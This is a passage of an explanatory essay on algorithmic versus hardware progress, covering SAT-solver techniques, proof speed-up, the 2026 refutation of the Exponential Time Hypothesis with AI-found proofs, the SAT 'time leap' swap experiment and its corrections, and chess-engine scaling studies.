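The solver makes a replacement only if it reduces the number of clauses. This condition excludes nearly all possible definitions and leaves those that capture a repeated pattern. Saving one clause in six hardly matters, but larger patterns save more. If each of 100 variables appears in a clause with each of 100 others, 200 clauses can replace the 10,000. Another common source of such patterns is the requirement that at most one of many variables be true. The naive encoding uses one clause for every pair, or 4,950 clauses for 100 variables. A pigeonhole formula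 has one such requirement for each hole.

Search still matters once a solver has the rule. Norbert Manthey, Marijn Heule and Biere published bounded variable addition in 2012, but no competition winner used it until 2023, after Andrew Haberlandt, Harrison Green and Heule found a better way to choose between replacements that save the same number of clauses.

Symmetry breaking goes beyond resolution in a different way. Take the formula "x or y" and "not x or not y". Exchanging x and y leaves it unchanged, and its two solutions mirror each other. A solver can add the clause "not x or y", which removes the solution with x true and keeps the one with y true. The new clause does not follow from the formula, because one of the formula's solutions violates it. Resolution derives only consequences, so it could never produce this clause. The answer to the question "is there a solution?" stays the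 same, since one solution of each mirrored pair survives. (The number of solutions does change, so a program that counts solutions has to be more careful.)

The pigeonhole formulas are highly symmetric. With 11 pigeons, there are almost 40 million ways to rename the pigeons without changing the formula. A solver that ignores this symmetry may refute the same arrangement many times under different names. Balakrishnan Krishnamurthy showed in 1985 that resolution with an added symmetry rule has short proofs of the pigeonhole principle.

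Symmetry breaking doesn't help with a formula that has no symmetries, and a few irregular clauses can destroy the symmetries a formula has. Where it applies, it should help most with unsatisfiable formulas, because the solver has to rule out every assignment. The 2026 results fit this expectation. SAtRes report that their entry with the symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma won both the parallel track overall and its sub-track for unsatisfiable problems. But the entry also used a strong parallel solver, so its wins are only weak evidence that symmetry breaking helps most with unsatisfiable formulas.

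### Adding axioms

The rules so far add no assumptions about the world. In richer logics, such as those in which mathematicians reason about all whole numbers, adding axioms can also shorten proofs. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger system of arithmetic can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function can bound, a result known as his speed-up theorem. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later published a short proof of a version about adding a single axiom.

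Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Let A be a statement that T cannot prove, and measure the length of a proof by its number of symbols. Now suppose that some computable function f limits the speed-up: whenever T with the extra axiom A proves a theorem of T in L symbols, T alone can prove it in at most f(L) symbols. The argument shows that no such f exists:

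1. For any statement C, the statement "A or C" has a short proof in T with A added, because A is an axiom there.
2. T alone proves "A or C" exactly when T with "not A" added proves C.
3. A program could therefore use f to work out how long a proof of "A or C" in T might have to be. It could then check every possible proof up to that length and so decide whether T with "not A" proves C.
4. No program can decide this for every C. T with "not A" is a consistent theory that includes arithmetic, and the theorems of such theories are undecidable.

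For every computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of T has a proof of some length n in the larger theory but no proof in T of length f(n) or less. For example, let S be a sentence meaning "S has no proof in T with fewer than 10^100 symbols". If T is consistent, S is true, and it is provable in T by checking every shorter candidate, but that proof has at least 10^100 symbols. With the added axiom "T is consistent", S has a proof of a few pages.

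Even with perfect search, a reasoner that keeps the same axioms could never prove true statements that have no proof from those axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that such statements exist. The reasoner would also fail on theorems whose shortest proofs are too long to write down, though adding one axiom might let it prove some of these theorems quickly. How often this matters in practice is unclear, because most known examples are artificial.

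New axioms are also riskier than new definitions. The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski argument does not assume that A is true, so it applies equally to a false statement that T cannot refute. Shorter proofs are therefore no evidence that an axiom is true, and a reasoner that adopted axioms because they shorten proofs could end up proving falsehoods.

SAT has no unreachable truths of this kind, because a program can try all 2^n assignments of a formula with n variables. Every unsatisfiable formula also has a resolution proof with fewer than 2^(n+1) clauses, which one can read off from a complete backtracking search. A stronger proof system can save an exponential amount of work, as it does for pigeonhole formulas, but no more. Chess and Go are also finite, so a program with unlimited time could play them perfectly by search alone. For SMT, whether a program can decide every formula depends on the theory.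 It can for formulas about whole numbers that use only addition and comparison, but once unknowns can multiply each other, no program answers every question correctly. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Haken's theorem limits solvers that use resolution, and a completely different method might not be subject to that limit. Limits on all possible methods are much harder to prove, so for a quarter of a century researchers worked with an assumption instead, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains ETH in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which clauses have at most three alternatives. Under ETH, there is some constant c greater than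 zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables.

Faster algorithms had kept reducing the base of the exponential. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a branching algorithm from 1985 whose base is the golden ratio. By August 2026 the record belonged to a randomised algorithm, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems. Leaving aside smaller factors, the growth rates compare as follows:

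| Method | Growth with n | Value for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying all assignments | 2^n | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Branching algorithm of 1985 | 1.618^n | 7.9 × 10^20 |
| Record in August 2026 | 1.307^n | 4.3 × 10^11 |

If ETH were true, the base could keep falling but could never get arbitrarily close to 1.

It is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with its own algorithm and Lean proof. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding one.

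Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler version of the argument within days. John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports another, an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. They used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own.

For a formula with n variables and m clauses, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

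The first factor is polynomial, and O(...) hides constants. The important part is the fraction log log n / √(log n), roughly the exponent per variable. Under ETH, this exponent would stay above some fixed positive number, but here it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The same holds for clauses with up to k alternatives, for any fixed k. This also refutes SETH, the stronger version of the hypothesis, under which the base would approach 2 as k increases.

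The exponent shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1 for illustration, it takes these values:

| Number of variables | Exponent per variable |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1.00 |
| 2^64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 0.50 |
| 2^1024 | 0.31 |
| 2^65536 | 0.06 |

The previous record corresponds to an exponent of 0.39 per variable. On these assumptions, the new algorithm would overtake it at about 2^560 variables, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

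The actual constants are worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does more than try all assignments. The version that attains the bound above is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and the version in the main text is one below 2^(10^10) variables. No computer could store a formula large enough to benefit from either version.

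Researchers had used ETH and SETH to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithms. One such problem is finding k members of a network who are all connected to one another. If ETH were true, checking every group of k would be essentially the best method. The premise of these arguments has now been refuted, and texts that treat ETH as an open hypothesis are out of date. But Fortnow points out that the conclusions may still be true for other reasons.

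P versus NP remains open, because the new running time is still far more than polynomial. The result also does not speed up some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest tour through n cities, for which the best algorithms still take about 2^n steps. Translating the tour problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL. The prediction is plausible but unproven. Szeider's thresholds support it for OpenAI's algorithm, but they cannot rule out a better one, and O'Donnell and Kintali aimed for simplicity rather than speed. Fortnow also admits in the post that he failed to foresee AI systems finding proofs by themselves within five years.

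The exponential lower bounds for resolution are theorems, so they still hold after the refutation. On the random formulas of Chvátal and Szemerédi, any solver that uses only resolution needs time exponential in the number of variables, while the new algorithm needs less time once the formulas are large enough. The algorithm must therefore do something that no search for resolution proofs can reproduce efficiently, however well the search chooses its steps.

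## Old and new SAT solvers on hardware of 1999 and 2019

A swap experiment separates software gains from hardware gains by running old solvers on new hardware and new solvers on old hardware. Competition results can't separate them, because solvers and processors improved over the same years. Proof complexity limits how much better search can help, but it doesn't measure how much solvers have improved so far.

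Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared a "software team" of three recent solvers on a computer from 1999 with a "hardware team" of three solvers from around 2000 on a computer from 2019. Sebastian Stiller's thought experiment about mixed-integer programming inspired the comparison. The software team did slightly better, but two of the three old solvers turned out to give wrong answers, and a corrected run from 2021 changes several of the conclusions.

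### Machines, solvers and problems

The old machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and 1.5 GB of memory. Fichte and colleagues wanted the oldest computer that could still run current software. They rejected a Pentium II because it could use only 512 MB of memory, and a modern operating system and solver together need at least 1 GB. The new machine had two 3.00 GHz Intel Xeon processors and 128 GB of memory. Its clock speed was more than six times that of the old machine. Its real advantage is larger, because a modern processor also does more in each cycle and has much bigger caches, but the experiment did not measure it.

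Fichte and colleagues gave each solver 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per problem on both machines. Raising the memory limit to 1 GB made very little difference to the solvers they tested with it. They left out parallel solvers because the old machine had no parallel hardware.

Many old solvers had disappeared or no longer worked. The source code of siege seems to be lost, and only compiled versions survive. BerkMin, another successful solver of the time, would not run on a recent version of Linux. The old team of 2020 was GRASP (1996), zChaff (2001, a version of Chaff) and siege (2003). The new team was MapleSat19 and CaDiCaL, first and second in the 2019 SAT Race, and a 2016 version of Glucose.

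The problems had to be hard enough to challenge a modern solver and small enough for a computer from 1999. Fichte and colleagues rejected a collection from the early 1990s because Glucose solved almost all of its problems in under a second each, and recent competition problems because some were too large for the old machine. They chose a set of 200 problems. In a trial on modern hardware, Glucose had solved 189 of them in an average of 86 seconds each.

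Hoos, Kaufmann and colleagues describe the method behind this set in *Robust Benchmark Set Selection for Boolean Constraint Solvers*. They took problems from the SAT competitions of 2009, 2011 and 2012 and ran five of the best solvers of 2012 on them, with a limit of 900 seconds. They discarded the problems that none of the five could solve and those that all five solved within 90 seconds. They sampled mainly problems of medium difficulty from the rest and limited how many could come from any group of similar problems.

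### The result of 2020

The table gives the number of problems each solver finished, out of 200.

| Solver | Year | Pentium III (1999) | Xeon (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| **Old solvers, total** | | **158** | **240** |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| **New solvers, total** | | **281** | **573** |

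The totals are out of 600. From a starting total of 158, new hardware alone raised the total to 240, a gain of 82, and new software alone raised it to 281, a gain of 123. Both together raised it to 573, a gain of 415. The separate gains add up to 205, so the other 210, about half of the improvement, appeared only when new solvers ran on the new machine.

On the new hardware, the old solvers solved 82 more problems than on the old hardware, and the new solvers solved 292 more. The new solvers solved 123 more problems than the old ones on the old machine and 333 more on the new one. Because the gain from hardware depends on the software, and vice versa, neither can be given a single share of the credit.

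Software's advantage depends on how one compares the teams. It leads 281 to 240 when the problems solved by each solver are added up, but each team's virtual best solver solved 124 problems. The old solvers did worse individually, but the sets of problems they solved overlapped less.

Fichte and colleagues also compared the solvers in pairs, giving a point to whichever solved more problems, and reported a score of 7 to 1 for software. Three solvers against three make nine pairs, so one point is missing, and their table gives 8 to 1. MapleSat19 solved 77 problems on the old machine, more than either GRASP (76) or zChaff (71) on the new one, but received only one point for those two wins. Both scores make the result look more lopsided than it was, because a lead of one problem earns as much as a lead of 35.

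### Wrong answers and a corrected run

The 2020 experiment did not check the solvers' answers. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) report that zChaff declared an unsatisfiable problem satisfiable within 0.1 seconds, without making any guesses. GRASP gave the same wrong answer. They counted nine discrepancies for the hardware team and called the experiment "bogus". Biere developed CaDiCaL, one of the software team's solvers. When he and his colleagues repaired old solvers for their own study, the wrong answers came from fixed size limits in the code that reads the input and, in zChaff, from code unsuited to 64-bit machines.

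Such faults probably explain why GRASP solved only three more problems on a machine with more than six times the clock speed. A solver that misreads a problem can give an answer almost immediately, so a faster processor doesn't help.

In an extended version of their paper, last updated in February 2021, Fichte and colleagues checked the solvers' answers. They could compare only the verdicts, because the old solvers do not write proofs. They dropped GRASP because of a bug in its input code and zChaff because it gave nine wrong answers, and added Forklift and Jerusat, both from 2003. They also ran the Xeon at 2.60 GHz instead of 3.00 GHz to make the results easier to reproduce.

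| Solver | Year | Pentium III (1999) | Xeon (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| siege | 2003 | 43 | 96 |
| Jerusat | 2003 | 38 | 71 |
| **Old solvers, total** | | **124** | **272** |
| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 72 | 187 |
| **New solvers, total** | | **277** | **559** |

Software's lead over hardware shrank from 41 problems to five, although Biere and colleagues had argued that the errors made the software team look worse than it was. Removing the wrong answers lowered zChaff's count on the new machine from 71 to 62, but Forklift solved 105 problems there, more than any old solver in the first experiment.

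A lead of five out of 600 is too small to be meaningful. On the Pentium III, siege solved 37 problems in the first version and 43 in the second, and MapleSat19 went from 77 to 72, although Fichte and colleagues report no change to that machine. They give one count per solver and machine, without the shuffled repetitions that Katebi and colleagues used to average out luck.

The other comparisons are just as close. The best solver of each team solved 105 problems, and the worst solved 72 for software and 71 for hardware. Hardware now leads on the virtual best solver, by 134 to 124. The extended version still calls software the clear winner on the best, worst and average solver, but its figures do not support this. It also misreports the pairwise score again, giving 4 to 3 when the table shows 5 to 3 with one tie.

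### Gains that need both changes

The correction also changes the decomposition. The last column shows the part of the combined gain that remains after subtracting the two separate gains.

| Version and measure | Hardware alone | Software alone | Both | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, three solvers (of 600) | 82 | 123 | 415 | 210 |
| 2020, virtual best (of 200) | 37 | 37 | 111 | 37 |
| 2021, three solvers (of 600) | 148 | 153 | 435 | 134 |
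| 2021, virtual best (of 200) | 81 | 71 | 145 | −7 |

The remainder is about half of the combined gain in the first row, a third in the second, slightly less than a third in row three, and slightly negative in the last row. Half the progress therefore depends on combining new software with new hardware only for the first set of solvers and under one way of counting.

Even a large remainder is no proof that the new solvers exploit the new hardware especially well. A time limit can produce one by itself. Suppose new hardware makes every solver ten times faster, new software does the same, and the limit is 900 seconds:

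| | Old software, old hardware | One of the two new | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5,000 s (fails) | 500 s (solved) | 50 s (solved) |
| Problem B | 50,000 s (fails) | 5,000 s (fails) | 500 s (solved) |

On problem B, the whole gain appears only when both changes are made, even though the two speedups just multiply. On problem A, either change alone is enough, so adding the two separate gains counts the problem twice and leaves a negative remainder. The remainder in a real experiment therefore depends heavily on how many problems are like A and how many are like B.

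Cases like B were common because of how the problems were selected. Hoos and colleagues had kept only problems that at least one of five solvers from 2012 could finish in 900 seconds, and removed those that were easy for all five. Solvers from 2003 could not solve many of the remaining problems on a 1999 machine, while solvers from 2019 could solve nearly all of them on a 2019 machine.

This selection also created the ceiling of 200. New solvers on the new machine finished 573 of 600 in the first version, and their virtual best solver finished 198 of 200, so they had almost no room to improve. With harder problems, their lead over the other three combinations might have been larger, and the remainder would probably have been larger too. The ceiling also explains the negative figure in the table. The old virtual best solver started from 53 problems, and adding gains of 81 and 71 gives 205,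 more than the set contains.

The ceiling also hides much of the later progress in software. The 2008 version of MiniSat ran outside the two teams. On the Pentium III, where no solver came near 200, the count rose from 43 for Forklift to 83 for MiniSat and 105 for Glucose, so about a third of the gain came after 2008. On the Xeon, the counts for the same solvers were 105, 173 and 188, so less than a fifth of the gain came after 2008.

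Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who implemented several generations of methods in one uniform style, without hardware-specific tricks. In the extended version, his plain backtracking solver (DPLL) finished six problems on each machine, while his clause-learning solver finished 30 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. Hardware alone therefore added no problems, clause learning alone added 24, and the two together added 92. Tuning for modern processors cannot explain the other 68, because Knuth's solvers had none. A faster machine can only add problems that a solver was already close to finishing, and the backtracking solver had no such problems.

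The correction also greatly changed the results for Knuth's solvers. In the 2020 version, his backtracking solver with preprocessing finished 4 problems on the old machine and 45 on the new one, an increase that Fichte and colleagues singled out as remarkable. In the extended version, it finished 12 on both. They don't explain the change between versions, but wrong answers are an obvious possible cause.

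### MapleSat19 on the old machine

In 2020, MapleSat19 solved 195 problems on the new machine, a Xeon, more than any other solver. On the old machine, a Pentium III, it solved 77, the fewest of the new solvers. In the corrected run, it solved one problem fewer than Glucose on the new machine and 33 fewer on the old one.

Fichte and colleagues say they have no good explanation for MapleSat19's trouble on the old machine. They first considered memory, because MapleSat19 keeps a record even of learned clauses it has deleted, but they did not see it run out. Simplification during the search is also an unlikely cause, since CaDiCaL uses it too and did well on the old machine. The 2019 version of Lingeling, another solver outside the teams, had the same trouble, finishing 67 problems on the Pentium III where the 2013 version finished 85. They suspect data structures that rely on large caches, the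 policies for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

The time limit is another possible cause. Going by clock speed alone, 900 seconds on the Pentium III correspond to about 160 seconds on the Xeon at 2.60 GHz. Recent competitions allow 5,000 seconds, so a solver tuned for them can start slowly and still do well. Counting the instances each solver finishes in its first 160 seconds on the Xeon would help to test this. If MapleSat19 trailed there too, a slow start would be a better explanation than the caches.

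If the caches are responsible, some software progress exists only on modern machines. Tests on a Pentium III would then understate how much the new solvers have improved, and part of the remainder in the decomposition would exist because software gains really do depend on hardware.

### Biases in the design

The corrected run compares solvers from 2003 with solvers from 2016 and 2019, a software gap of 13 to 16 years. The hardware gap is 20 years, from 1999 to 2019. Including GRASP in the first version made the software gap longer, but GRASP's results were unreliable.

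The old solvers also benefited from modern system software. Both machines ran recent versions of Linux, because old versions are hard to find and lack drivers for new machines. Fichte and colleagues also compiled the old solvers with recent compilers wherever they had the source code. Operating systems and compilers are software too, but their two decades of improvement count for neither team. The results for old solvers on the old machine may differ from what a user in 2003 would have seen.

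The choice of problems favours the new solvers. Earlier versions of Glucose and Lingeling were among the five solvers that Hoos and colleagues used to decide which problems were too easy or too hard. A problem that all five failed on could not enter the set, even if a 2003 solver handled it well. Biere and colleagues also note that developers test new techniques on problems from past competitions. By 2019, developers had had at least seven years to test their solvers on these problems, which the developers of Forklift and siege had never seen.

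The limits on memory and cores put the new machine at a disadvantage. Solvers could use only 512 MB of its 128 GB of memory. The experiment also excluded parallel solvers, so it did not measure the benefit of additional cores, one of the main ways hardware has improved since single-core speeds began to grow more slowly in the 2000s. It therefore compares progress in software with the progress of a single core that has little memory.

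These biases have opposite effects, and nobody has measured how large they are. Biere and colleagues also object that the single set of 200 problems is small and uncommon, and Fichte and colleagues warn that their own conclusions might not generalise to other problems.

The software improvements include better choices about what to explore, simplification of the formula and faster data structures. The swap doesn't separate their effects, so the software gain can't be attributed to search alone. The comparison also leaves out the gain from clause learning, probably the largest single improvement, because all the solvers in both teams use it.

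### From "no clear winner" to "dominates"

The 2020 paper concludes that there was "no clear winner" and that the software team had a slight advantage, and infers that progress in algorithms mattered at least as much as progress in hardware. This was a fair reading of its totals, 281 against 240. The extended version repeats it almost word for word, although its own totals, 277 and 272, are much closer.

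Fichte and colleagues, now joined by Daniel Le Berre, make a stronger claim in their 2023 article *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*. They write that hardware makes old solvers faster, but algorithmic progress "dominates" and drives SAT solving today. As evidence they cite the 2020 version, whose old team included the two faulty solvers.

The data do not support "dominates". In the corrected run, new software added 287 problems on the modern machine and new hardware added 282 for the new solvers, so a fair comparison again ends in a near tie. The gap looks large only if the 287 is compared with the 148 problems that new hardware added for the old solvers. The part about today's SAT solving is easier to defend, because single cores have improved more slowly since the 2000s and software may have contributed more of the recent gains, but an experiment with only two points in time cannot test that.

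The corrected run suggests that, on these problems, about 15 years of solver improvements helped roughly as much as moving from a Pentium III to a single core of a 2019 Xeon. The Xeon core was at least 5.6 times as fast, going by clock rates, and probably a good deal faster than that.

No independent group appears to have repeated the swap for SAT since 2020, though there have been similar tests with chess engines. Fichte and colleagues did not plan to repeat it soon. They feared that an open call would lead developers to optimise their current solvers for old hardware, which would put the old solvers at an unfair disadvantage.

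## Old and new chess engines at equal computing power

Comparing old and new hardware is easier for chess engines than for SAT solvers, because it doesn't require an old computer. An engine's strength depends largely on how many positions it examines before each move, so an experimenter can imitate a slower machine by limiting that number or the thinking time.

Much of the evidence concerns Stockfish, an open-source engine that has been among the strongest for over a decade. According to the project's blog, Stockfish introduced its first neural evaluation, a scoring function fitted to data, on 6 August 2020. Versions up to 11 had no neural evaluation, and their gains came from search, hand-written chess knowledge and faster code. Later versions also gained from learning.

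### How a classical engine chooses a move

An average chess position offers about 35 legal moves. A classical engine looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that White will always pick the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest. This procedure, called minimax, would have to follow 35^8 lines of play, or about 2.3 trillion, to look eight moves ahead (four for each side).

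Alpha-beta pruning gets the same result by examining far fewer positions. Suppose the engine is playing White and has found that one move keeps the game level. If Black can answer a second move by winning a knight, that move is already worse than the first, so the engine can skip Black's other answers to it. The saving depends on luck or good judgement about which answers to try first, because the engine might have examined 30 harmless ones before finding the one that wins the knight.

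Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the best case in 1975. If the engine always tries the best move first, a search to depth d with b moves in each position has to score only

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. For 35 moves and depth 8, that is 2 × 35^4 − 1, or about 3 million. The exponent halves because one good answer is enough to reject a move, so at every second level the engine can mostly look at a single move. Perfect ordering therefore lets an engine search about twice as deep in the same time. Real engines approximate it by searching to depth 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, each time starting with the moves that did best in the previous round.

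With good move ordering, the number of positions grows about sixfold per level instead of 35-fold, according to Regan in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so the engine saves more work by storing each searched position's score and search depth in a hash table and looking them up the next time.

None of this changes the engine's score, apart from rare errors in the hash table, but selective reductions can. Late move reductions search the first few moves to full depth and the rest less deeply, assuming those are probably bad. The null-move technique lets the opponent move twice in a row, and if the engine's position is still good enough, it stops searching that line. Both techniques can cause the engine to miss something, but Regan credits them with much of the gain from software and estimates that reductions can bring the growth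 in positions per level below a factor of two. An engine that searches a million positions can reach a depth of between 7 and 8 with sixfold growth, and nearly 20 with twofold growth.

The scores at the end of each line come from the evaluation function, which programmers wrote by hand in classical engines. A pawn counts as 100, a knight or bishop as 300 to 350, a rook as about 500 and a queen as 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for factors such as mobility and king safety. Programmers chose these factors, but in later years they set the weights by testing them in huge numbers of games, so part of the progress of even the classical engines came from data.

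*Useful data*, a collection of measurements on the Stockfish project's wiki, gives an idea of how much more selective the search became. Stockfish 9 examined 208 million positions to reach depth 30 from the starting position, and the last version before the neural evaluation examined 41 million. These figures come from a single search per version, and they overstate the progress if the newer version reaches depth 30 by searching less carefully.

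### Stockfish 8 on the computers of the 1990s

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2020, examines how well a modern engine would play on an old PC. (A hardware overhang exists when computers could do much more than current algorithms achieve on them.) Hippke simulated about 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, a classical version from 2016, played against slowed-down copies of itself and against older engines. He varied the number of positions the engine could search per game and used old benchmarks to convert these numbers into processor speeds and then into years.

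At full speed, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. At the speed of a good PC from 1997, its rating was still about 3,000. It fell to 2,850, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 million instructions per second, a speed that a 486 processor from 1994 could reach. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke concluded that better algorithms were worth at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

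He repeated the experiment in July 2021 and published the individual steps. Hippke, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, started from a rating of 3,302 that CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines, had measured for Stockfish 8 on an Athlon processor. The engine examined about 777,000 positions per second on that machine and had 15 minutes for 40 moves, which gave it 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke then matched the engine against itself with half the time, matched that version against one with a quarter, and continued through twelve halvings. He played 100 games per match at first and 1,000 in the later ones. The individual results are noisy, so the table groups them by fours:

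| Positions per move | Rating | Total loss | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 97 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 403 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 899 | 225 |

This time he dated Kasparov's level to 1997 instead of 1994. Ordinary PC engines of the time reached that level in about 2006, so the gap was still about ten years.

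The revised date is hard to reconcile with his own figures. Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level when it searches between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran it at 6,200 positions per second, so it would have needed 11 to 22 seconds per move to reach that level, while the 1997 match allowed about three minutes. A date of 1997 seems to fit only if the engine has about one second per move. With tournament time, the figures support the original date of 1994 or an earlier one.

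No such date can be precise, though, because Kasparov earned his rating against people and Stockfish 8 earned its rating against other programs. Hippke also kept the memory constant, although a PC from 1994 had far less than a modern one. That probably matters little, because a slow machine fills its hash table more slowly, and *Useful data* reports no measurable loss in one-minute games when Stockfish 15.1 had a table of 16 megabytes instead of 64, and a loss of 48 points at one megabyte. However, nobody had optimised Stockfish 8 for a 486, and Hippke guesses that doing so might make it a few times faster.

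### Each doubling of speed adds less

In the table of halvings, doubling the engine's speed added about 225 points at the slowest speeds but only 24 at the fastest. Ken Thompson had seen an early sign of these diminishing returns with his chess machine Belle around 1980. Regan recounts that each extra level of depth was worth about 200 points at first, and that a later experiment by Thompson and Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond depth 7.

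Stockfish's developers have measured the same effect. According to *Useful data*, eight times as much thinking time added 218 points in games of one minute per side, or 73 per doubling. In ten-second games, two of its results together imply that the same increase adds about 393 points, or 131 per doubling. The common rule of 60 or 70 points per doubling is therefore close to the gain in one-minute games but only about half the gain in ten-second games.

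The gain from each doubling also depends on the engine. Hippke compared his results with an older experiment on Houdini 3, another classical engine. Houdini's gain fell below 70 points per doubling at about 4 million positions per move, and Stockfish 8's at about 1 million. Stockfish's developers need thousands of games to test each change, so they test most changes in very fast games, which may explain the difference.

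Over the whole history of computer chess, the returns on added computing power look better. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a 2022 study of chess, Go and three other fields, reports that linear improvement required exponential growth in computing power, which for chess means a roughly constant gain per doubling. Both results can be right, because Hippke slowed down one fixed program, whereas historically programmers kept writing new engines as computers got faster.

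### Are newer engines only better suited to bigger computers?

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted the answer as evidence of how easily research effort improves software in general, including future AI.

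His design requires two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the experimenter measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter measures how much computing power the old engine needs to play as well. If the new engine wins the first match with a hundredth of the old engine's computing power, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new engine's computing power in the second, much of the progress appears only on big machines.

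Hippke's slowed-down Stockfish had already covered most of the first match. He later made the comparison with Fritz, the engine that won the 1995 world computer championship. Stockfish 8 could have won that event with about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the necessary computing power to much less than a thousandth. Hardware therefore contributed several times as much as software to reaching the 1995 level of play. Software contributed more to reaching the 2015 level, because more computing power could hardly have brought the old engine up to modern strength.

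In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, on a modern computer for 1,000 games against a recent Stockfish. Rebel lost all of them. This shows that the gap is very large, but not how large. Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium was rated 1,129 points below Stockfish 13 on a modern machine, and even with a rating gap that size, the weaker engine would be expected to score one or two points in 1,000 games.

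Extra time for the weaker engine avoids this problem. In June 2020, Schröder, in *stockfish handicap matches*, pitted Stockfish 11, the last classical release, against engines that had up to 100 times as much time. Schröder is the author of Rebel. The strongest rivals of the day caught up quickly: Komodo 14 needed 2.5 times as much time to score over half the points, and Houdini 6 needed 3.5 times. Older names did much worse:

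| Opponent | CCRL rating | Score with equal time | Score with 10 times the time | Score with 100 times the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shredder 12 | 2,955 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 18% |
| Crafty 25.6 | 2,951 | 3% | 6.5% | 25% |
| Rybka 1.0 | 2,852 | (crashed) | 6% | 32.5% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,685 | 1% | 4.5% | 9% |

Stockfish 11 had a rating of 3,534 on the same list. Rybka 1.0 and Fruit 2.1 date from 2005, so a hundredfold advantage in time did not make up for 15 years of software improvements. The matches with this handicap lasted only 100 games each, so the percentages could easily be off by several points, but none of the four engines scored close to 50 percent. Schröder's result is probably the best evidence that classical engines improved a great deal at equal computing power, because neither side had a neural evaluation. Regan mentions a similar test from 2014, in which a new engine on a smartphone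 easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware 50 times as fast.

The two directions give different answers, as Christiano suspected, but this doesn't prove that programmers adapted their engines to big computers. Diminishing returns alone would produce the asymmetry, even if a new engine were 200 points stronger than an old one at every speed. In the slowest part of Hippke's table, where doubling the computing power adds 225 points, the old engine would need less than twice as much to catch up. In the fastest part, where a doubling adds 24 points, it would need about 300 times as much.

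Hippke also ran a smaller version of the second match, between Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Unlike Stockfish 3, Stockfish 13 has a neural evaluation. The older version needed about 32 times the computing power to match the newer one. Over the same period, good desktop processors became only about eight times as fast, going from 10 million positions per second to 78 million. This speedup raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The rating gap between the two versions was 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so Hippke concluded that computing power explains 30 to 50 per cent of the progress.

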